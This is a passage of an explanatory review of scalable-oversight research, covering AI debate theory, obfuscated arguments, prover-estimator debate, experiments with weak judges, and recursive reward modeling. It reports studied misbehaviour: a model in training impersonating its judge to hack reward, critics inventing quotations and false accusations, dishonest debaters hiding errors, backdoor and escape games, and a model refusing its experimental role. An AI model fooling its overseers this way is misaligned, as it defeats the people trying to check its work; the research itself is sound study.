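Unlike the reviewing AI in that example, debaters may not know where to look for an error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. They revised the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them, but they could not fix one problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

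Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who always knew which to dispute could use that ability to find the factors.

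Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that the test is far easier to verify than the search for factors. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, the debater starts with any answer, right or wrong, and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or accumulated enough false assumptions to derive almost anything.

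Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 steps when less than half of its tree was filled in. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is 37%.

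Spot checks do not help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 50 at random, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. A debater who knows where the error is can raise that to 100%. This is the whole advantage of having an opponent, and obfuscation removes it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

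They conclude that a judge whose debaters are limited to polynomial time can trust only answers that have a proof an efficient randomized checker could verify. This puts the judge close to the NP row of the table and far below PSPACE. They also think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could follow. An expert's confidence may rest on years of experience with a concept, but a debate requires stated reasons.

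### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a way to refute an obfuscated argument without finding the error. One AI, the prover, makes an argument, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In the 2026 version, a debate goes as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
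2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what the marks imply for the main claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses the same number. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains them.
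5. The prover chooses one subclaim to argue about next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round a person judges the claim that remains, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The estimator knows from the standard test that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. So it can assign a 90% chance to each subclaim and a 0% chance to all ten being true. The prover could pick a range and bet that 90% is too low. If a check revealed the truth, the prover would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, it would have to know something about where the factor is.

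Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a moderate multiple of the prover's computing power, the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot reliably tell from the truth. The multiple includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into very few subclaims in each round.

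A dishonest estimator could try a similar trick on an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 correct steps. The estimator says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Its estimate is then completely wrong for the main claim but off by only one percentage point for each step, so the prover can gain almost nothing by challenging any of them.

To prevent this, the proof requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of changing must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If 40 of 60 studies say so, critics have to overturn 10 of the 40 before the majority disappears. They could do that by giving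 each of the 40 a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4.

The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the definition, which now uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

An honest prover comes out ahead on average if its argument is stable and it can answer all its own subclaims. The stakes increase by a factor of ρ each round, so when the estimator or the human judge finally answers correctly, the prover wins back more than it has lost. But the guaranteed average gain is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels, or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. In training, developers would have to detect that gain among much larger random swings in the score.

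An argument that is correct but unstable can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones, and they would rather reject both. Beth Barnes, replying to the 2025 account, admired the mathematics but did not think it should change many people's views on how serious obfuscation is, because the protocol did not solve the original examples. In her view, a judge can always reject complicated arguments, but the difficulty is accepting the honest ones, and the physics debates suggest that some honest arguments are long chains. Irving agreed and wanted more experiments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a claim with enough independent evidence has a stable argument, but they leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent.

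Irving also said explicitly that the two debaters need similar abilities. If the prover were a much stronger model than the estimator, it could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against. The theory covers a judge weaker than both debaters, but it does not help when one debater is much weaker than the other.

### The judge's time and mistakes

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much of the judge's attention a debate requires. Halving the disputed computation each round can keep this low. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 halvings to narrow to the one step the judge checks, and doubling its length adds just one more round. Even so, training may involve more debates than people can judge, so Irving and colleagues suggest leaving most of them to a reward model.

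All of this assumes that the person gets the final step right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) says that earlier proofs about debate treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. The paper instead analyses a person who questions a single AI and sometimes makes mistakes. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. Adding checks catches more false claims but also makes the person more likely to reject a true one by accident.

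Suppose that on each check, a person passes a false claim 50% of the time and fails a true claim 5% of the time. Then 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones pass five checks in a row, while 0.1% of false claims and 60% of true ones pass ten. Whether any number of checks is good enough depends on how reliable the person is. Using smaller checks helps only if they are easier by enough to offset the need for more of them.

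A debate that comes down to one check avoids this build-up of errors, but the result is then only as reliable as that check. A debater might also learn which questions people tend to get wrong and steer the debate towards them. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the 2025 account, raised the problem of systematic bias, and Irving agreed that it could defeat the method however well the debaters played. Irving gave the example of safety research, which many organisations plan to have AI do, and where people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

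Irving and colleagues had already worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They suggested taking a majority vote, training the judges, giving more weight to better ones, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. They were less worried about unfamiliar subjects. A judge who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, could still accept that free functors are unique from three premises: free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, left adjoints are unique, and forgetful functors are unique. If the debaters agree on these premises, the judge only has to follow the form of the argument.

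This works if the judge can follow at least one small step. Irving and colleagues think debate works once a judge's ability is above some threshold, but whether people are above it is an empirical question. Irving remains more hopeful than some about supervising superhuman systems. In August 2026 he debated the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align such systems, and Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky could turn out to be right if, for example, the judge can't follow even the last step of an argument, and the proofs don't help in that case.

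### Learned facts or computation?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that the theory is probably about the wrong kind of advantage. The theory assumes an AI that can compute what people cannot. They think a future AI's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the universe that people have not. If they are right, a proof that takes the facts for granted does little to address the main problem.

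They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of a computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. They infer that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE. They think an AI that seems to solve an NP-hard problem has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

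The thesis implies that all computers face roughly the same limits, but not where those limits are, so Lechner and colleagues must also assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Such beliefs can be wrong, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. But the new algorithm for 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, is still far from polynomial, and no polynomial-time method is known, so the assumption has not been refuted.

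Cryptography also relies on certain problems being hard, but news about it is more difficult to interpret. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not say what the discoveries were or which systems they affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The discoveries could reflect weaknesses in particular designs rather than an efficient method for solving a problem that people had thought was hard.

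A bigger gap in the argument is that physical limits apply to people's reasoning too, and we can't tell from them how close anyone is to those limits. An AI could stay well below them and still reason much better than we do. In the 3-SAT result, for example, the AI systems had a reasoning advantage, because finding the algorithm took no new observation of the world and mathematicians could read the same literature.

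Lechner and colleagues could reply that the AI succeeded because training had taught it which approaches tend to work. That may be true, but a learned skill is different from a fact that the overseer lacks. Even AlphaFold learned largely from protein structures in a public database, where it found patterns that biologists with the same access had missed. The objection is much stronger for facts that come from observation, such as the contents of a server log.

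The mathematical part of their work models another kind of ignorance, in which the debaters do not know which arguments the judge will accept as proof and have to learn this from the verdicts. In each round, one debater proposes an answer and both present arguments. The debaters then see the judge's verdict but not the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the total number of wrong answers the debaters propose.

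Debaters who oppose each other do not always learn best. In one constructed example, debaters that work together make at most one mistake, while opponents can be wrong in half of all rounds, even though the judge never errs. Each opponent tries to limit its own losses, which does not always help it learn the right answer. Such examples show that competition can fail this way, but not how often it would in practice.

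Lechner and colleagues' result about judges who err is more troubling. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee they won't exceed when every verdict is correct. Now suppose that k verdicts are wrong. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which any learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. They also give a randomised method that never averages more than 16 × d × k mistakes, so the worst case is d × k up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers directly, k wrong answers lead to about k mistakes plus some smaller terms.

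Suppose a judge is wrong in 1% of 10,000 rounds, so k is 100, and d is 10. An ordinary learner would make somewhat more than 100 mistakes. On the worst problems, learning from debate could lead to about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, so a judge who was wrong 1% of the time would produce debaters that were wrong about 10% of the time.

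## Debate experiments in which the judge sees everything

The mathematical argument for debate concerns a judge who has all the evidence but reasons less well than the debaters. Most early experiments hid a story from the judge, so they tested an advantage in information rather than reasoning. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran debates both with and without a hidden text, which allowed a direct comparison.

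### Nine sets of questions

The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine existing collections, each turned into a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. For three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. For five others, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, everyone saw the same text. The ninth added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

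| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage when nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the best guide to oversight. Debate clearly helped these two judges when they lacked facts that it could supply, but it helped little or not at all when it could offer only better reasoning. Debate also made no clear difference on the image questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge.

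Simply giving the judge the article worked better than debate for every judge, including the weakest. The debaters passed on only some of what they had read, and their skill in interpreting it did not make up for what they left out. An overseer who can get the server log should therefore read it before having two AIs debate it.

One pair of tasks comes close to isolating the value of information. Both use GPQA, a set of science questions that skilled non-experts struggled to answer even with web access. In one version, neither the debaters nor the judge gets any extra material. In the other, the debaters can read an expert's explanation of the correct answer and quote it to the judge. The judge's unaided score is the same in both, so any extra benefit from debate in the second version must come from the explanation. However, the comparison favours debate, because a debater defending a wrong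 answer has to find support in a text written to justify the right one. It is also imprecise, because with 128 questions, an accuracy of around 60% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on groups of tasks rather than on GPQA alone.

They also read 24 debates with no hidden text in which their strongest judge had given the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles that asked what followed from a list of statements. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about questions from a collection on common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Another could be settled only by looking something up. The logic puzzles show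 that debate is a limited remedy for a reasoning advantage, because a correct objection doesn't help a judge who fails to recognise that it is correct.

### Judges who cannot program

Kenton and colleagues used models as judges. A group at New York University tried to create a much wider gap by asking people with no programming experience to judge debates about code. As *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains, each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. The judges could question the AIs and use a search engine.

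The gap here is partly in information and partly in reasoning. Someone who doesn't know what a percent sign means in Python lacks a fact that a search could supply, while following a loop through eleven repetitions takes reasoning. In principle, a dishonest AI could have exploited the missing facts by inventing consistent but false rules for Python. The judges did little to guard against this. They averaged about two searches per session or fewer, and several times they searched for a variable name, apparently thinking it was part of the language.

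The group ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right after 8 of the 10 debates in each pilot. They were right after all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. Ten cases are too few to rank the methods, since 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

The scores after consultancy were high because the consultants lied badly. One had to argue that the sentence "Hello world" begins with the word "I", and it appealed to the function's "abstract logic". Claude 3 Opus, which the group used in the second pilot, refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. In that pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 66% when the consultant argued for it and 88% when the consultant argued against it. These averages imply that the consultant argued for the right answer in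 eight of the ten sessions, so only two tested whether it could deceive the judge. In the postmortem, the group does not count the pilots as evidence against debate, because a fair test needs an AI that can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

### A critic who may agree

The NYU group had to push its models to defend answers they did not believe. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) avoids this problem. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. After further speeches from both, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is fairer than the usual form of consultancy because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

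The judge saw the full problem and the solution. The problems were 976 programming contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored the verdicts using tests and answer grids that neither the models nor the judge could see.

They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For each kind of solution, correct and incorrect, it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" (or "incorrect") verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of the correct (or incorrect) solutions that the judge identifies. Then:

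F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 = (F1 for correct solutions + F1 for incorrect solutions) / 2

Suppose 60.8% of solutions are correct, as in one set of puzzles, and the judge approves every solution. Its accuracy is 60.8%. For correct solutions, precision is 0.608, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.756. For incorrect solutions, F1 is 0 because the judge finds none. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is therefore 0.378.

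The table shows the five pairings. The middle columns give the share of problems each model could solve alone, and the last column gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
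| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, and the researchers consider that estimate more reliable. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

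The size of the gap between debater and judge does not explain which pairings gained. The three code pairings have similar gaps, yet only one gained. The researchers propose that a gain requires two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the criticism instead of trusting it. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was either no better than the judge or less than one point better. The judges in those pairings also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Among correct verdicts, the share in which gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% to 53%. For the other three judges, the share stayed at or above 88%.

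*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes an example of each outcome. In the successful one, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below a limit, but the limit was too low. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the question and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that a tree with 3 points needs a total of at least 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge worked through this counterexample, which served as a certificate of the fault, and rejected the program.

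In the failed example, the critic correctly noted that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks and wrote that the program treated zero as a special case, although the code had no such rule. It then approved the program with high confidence. The judge had the code and an exact description of the fault, so more information would not have helped.

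### Checking the critic or following it

A critic can improve a judge's verdicts either because the judge understands the objection or because it adopts the critic's opinion without understanding it. In the three pairings where the judge's verdicts improved, its score ended up within three points of the critic's, which fits either explanation.

In a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the judges' work is probably "just rubber stamping", even though the judges' instructions tell them to check both sides. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop would occur even without rubber stamping, because problems that mislead the critic tend to be hard. The high rates of checking do not rule out rubber stamping, because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct.

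When the researchers had the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judge the same transcripts, it scored 0.81 after consultancy, up from 0.69 for the smaller judge. After debate it scored 0.84, almost the same as the smaller judge's 0.83. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate raised the weaker judge to about the level of the stronger model, but a judge already close to that level improved little.

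Following a better critic is sensible if the critic is honest, and these critics had no reason to mislead the judge. Julian Michael objected in a comment that the setup was not adversarial and sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a marking system with an extra step. Debate is supposed to work even when an AI tries to mislead the judge, but a judge that copies its critic has no defence against a dishonest critic.

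Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often and lopsided verdicts lower the score even when both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline. The update added olympiad mathematics and reports gains from debate over consultancy in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains is for the gpt-oss models, whose judge scored 0.75 after a debate and 0.68 after a consultancy. But the same judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, so debate left its score unchanged while consultancy lowered it. The smaller Qwen judge scored 0.63 on mathematics from the solution alone and 0.58 after a debate. But the three original gains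 all remain when debate is compared with the solution alone.

### One critique was enough

Removing every speech after the critic's first made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds of debate were no better than one.

This leaves the most ambitious part of the theory untested. The proofs rely on much longer exchanges than a proposed solution followed by one objection. A programming contest solution is also short enough for a critic to point directly to the fault.

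The researchers describe their two conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, not an established law. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either is enough on its own. The puzzles were also much harder than the code, which makes it hard to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

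In an earlier version of the project, the judge appeared to see everything but lacked information needed to determine the answer. The researchers used BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, and found that debate led judges to approve 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. But many of those solutions were not really wrong. One task asked for a series as long as the number of days in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge agreed, but the hidden test required nine. Better reasoning about the question could not have revealed that. A review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, most often an ambiguous specification. Measuring a reasoning advantage therefore requires checking that the question determines the answer.

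### Letting the AIs change their minds

A judge that follows whichever AI seems more reliable might do better if the AIs resolved their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) tests this idea. Two strong models answer a difficult multiple-choice question. If they disagree and one is right, they have up to five rounds to find the "crux", the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Either model may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange. In the debate condition, each model must keep defending its first answer.

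The test used 620 questions, including some from GPQA, with two pairs of strong models and two weak judges. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's own answer | 64.6% |

One of the two consultants was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Disagreement resolution beat 50%, but on average it was less accurate than accepting the stronger consultant's original answer. The results also depended on which models were paired. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, accuracy reached 67.6%, slightly above Kimi's own 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 56.5%, below the 59.3% that judges achieved by reading two independent opinions.

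With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions, but did about three points worse than debate for stronger judges. This is because the consultants nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accepting an agreed answer takes almost no ability, while a stronger judge could have used the debate to spot an error that both consultants ended up sharing.

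This method therefore replaces the overseer's reasoning instead of improving it. It is useful when the consultants are trying to be accurate, as the study assumes. But two AIs that both wanted approval for a faulty payment fix could agree that it worked.

### Debate as a source of reward

The experiments above used models without further training. A harder test is whether a judge remains reliable when training rewards an AI for convincing it. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported such a test on competition-style mathematics, where the judge saw the whole problem.

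The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for evaluation. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The critic was the same model with different instructions, and it received the share of the reward that the solver did not.

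Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. Kenton and colleagues measured it as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects:

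MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If MCC falls while rewards rise, the model is getting better at convincing the judge without a matching improvement in its answers.

In the baseline, the model began adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, the impersonation did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable because, on a task without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training.

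The effect on peak accuracy was smaller. Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Accuracy with debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see whether the two sides were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training, and the solver after about 40%.

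Kenton and colleagues do not know why, but a further experiment suggests a possible reason. They trained critics with access to the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent. If so, the judge's reasoning limits how much a critic can achieve, even when the critic has learned to recognise wrong answers.

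Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented critics from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

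The clearest example came from a deliberately weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its verdict. Critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed them, although it had the original text and could have checked their claims against it. A verified-quotation tool like the one in the reading experiments would have exposed the invented quotations.

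Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. In the May experiments, by contrast, later speeches added nothing, possibly because the critics had not been trained to win and seldom invented faults, which left little for a reply to correct. A critic trained to win makes false accusations, and the solver can expose them in its reply.

### Four games and one rating

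Researchers have also tried to predict how well oversight will work as AI improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an AI, called Houdini. Each model received a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G for the Guard and E_H for Houdini, then:

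Probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and the whole chain fails if any one check fails.

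| Game | What the AI knows and the overseer does not | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Which player is secretly the Mafia | Identify that player from the discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Possibly some learned facts (both see the whole question) | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The input that triggers a planted fault | Decide whether the code contains such a fault | 10.0% |
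| Wargames | Its own plans for escaping | Choose precautions that prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The 51.7% that makes debate look by far the safest is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues point out that a player acting at random would almost never win the other games.

The games also differ in what puts the overseer at a disadvantage. Mafia depends mainly on an information advantage, since anyone who could see the secret roles would win immediately. In Backdoor Code, the overseer sees the entire program and must find the fault by analysis, although knowing the trigger would reduce the search to a single check. The debate estimate uses the same questions about common misconceptions as Kenton and colleagues, so no text is hidden from the judge, although the debaters may know facts the judge does not. Engels and colleagues rated debates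 about a hidden article separately. A rating records how often the overseer wins, so it cannot show whether a weak overseer needs to see more of the evidence or to analyse it better.

The curves show how much an overseer gains from greater general ability, but that gain can depend on the evidence available. In the invented example with the log file, replacing the weak reasoner with the strong one added 5 points without the file and 20 points with it. Predictions from a curve fitted without the file would underestimate how much a more capable overseer could achieve with the file.

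A rating can also combine different skills on the AI's side. In Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues found that more capable models won more often because they were better at producing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable models.

A chain of overseers has the same limitation. Each overseer can improve the reasoning, but if none of them has the server log, the last one still cannot tell that the repeated payment requests arrive after thirty seconds.

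## Recursive reward modeling and evaluation in parts

Recursive reward modeling also builds a chain of AI systems, but a person at the end of the chain gives the verdict. Each AI does part of the work of evaluating the next one, such as checking a sum or looking up a date.

The method depends on the premise that judging work is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point to science, where writing an outstanding paper takes expertise and brilliance, but a large network of reviewers routinely assesses papers. They accept that the premise fails for some tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions, where anyone who can judge the answer could have given it. But if the AI also has to explain its answer, they expect the explanation to be easier to check than to write.

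### Training the assistants first

Training proceeds in rounds.

1. People rate an AI's work on a task they can judge alone. Developers train this first AI, A₁, with a reward model based on the ratings.
2. Developers give a second AI, A₂, a harder task. A₁ helps people judge the results, for example by summarising a long document or solving a small problem that they hand over to it. These assisted ratings train A₂.
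3. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and so on.

If A₂ runs experiments and writes a research paper, A₁ might check only whether the paper reports the results accurately. Each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, because otherwise people could not have trained the assistant.

The parts of the evaluation also have to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check a paper's figures but nobody checks whether results are missing, training will not discourage A₂ from leaving out inconvenient results. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger ones in the next AI. If developers could keep such errors within bounds, they could argue step by step, starting from A₁, that every AI in the chain is aligned.

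### Judging a long report

Suppose an AI writes a 200-page report recommending that a city replace its busiest bus route with a tram. The official who has to decide whether to approve it has one afternoon and several AI assistants. The assistants do the following.

| Task | Finding | What the assistant supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Look up passenger numbers in the bus company's records | The route carries 24,000 people a day, not 31,000 | Information |
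| Look up what the trams cited as models cost | Two of the four went far over budget | Information |
| Recalculate the construction cost | 14 km at £38 million per km is £532 million, not £352 million | Reasoning |
| Check whether the conclusion follows | The report counts 40 years of benefits but only 30 years of costs | Reasoning |
| Look for risks the report leaves out | The route crosses a bridge that, according to the city's engineers, cannot carry a tram | Both |

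The official could have found the two reasoning errors by reading the report more slowly, and can confirm both in a minute now that an assistant has pointed them out. Confirming the passenger numbers requires checking the bus company's records. The assistants can reduce the AI's information advantage only because those records exist and someone on the official's side can access them.

The report also predicts that the tram will carry 45,000 people a day within ten years. Suppose the AI based this estimate on patterns it learned in training from text about thousands of cities, and it cannot point to a document that supports the figure. The official can divide the forecast into questions about population, fares and parking, but the answers will depend on the same patterns, so no assistant can look them up.

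### Iterated amplification

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In iterated amplification, a person, H, answers a question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing these to copies of the current AI, X. The person and the copies together are written as Amplifyᴴ(X), and developers train X to give their joint answer directly. The improved X can handle harder subquestions, so the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In recursive reward modeling, the assisted person rates the AI's work instead of producing an answer for it to copy, so the AI can find solutions that the person would not have thought of.

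Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five mathematical puzzles. One of them amounts to finding where a card ends up after a machine shuffles a 64-card pack 40 times, always in the same way. To answer, H asks where the card will be after 20 shuffles, and then where a card in that position will be after 20 more. Each of these questions splits again, until the only question left is where a single shuffle moves a card.

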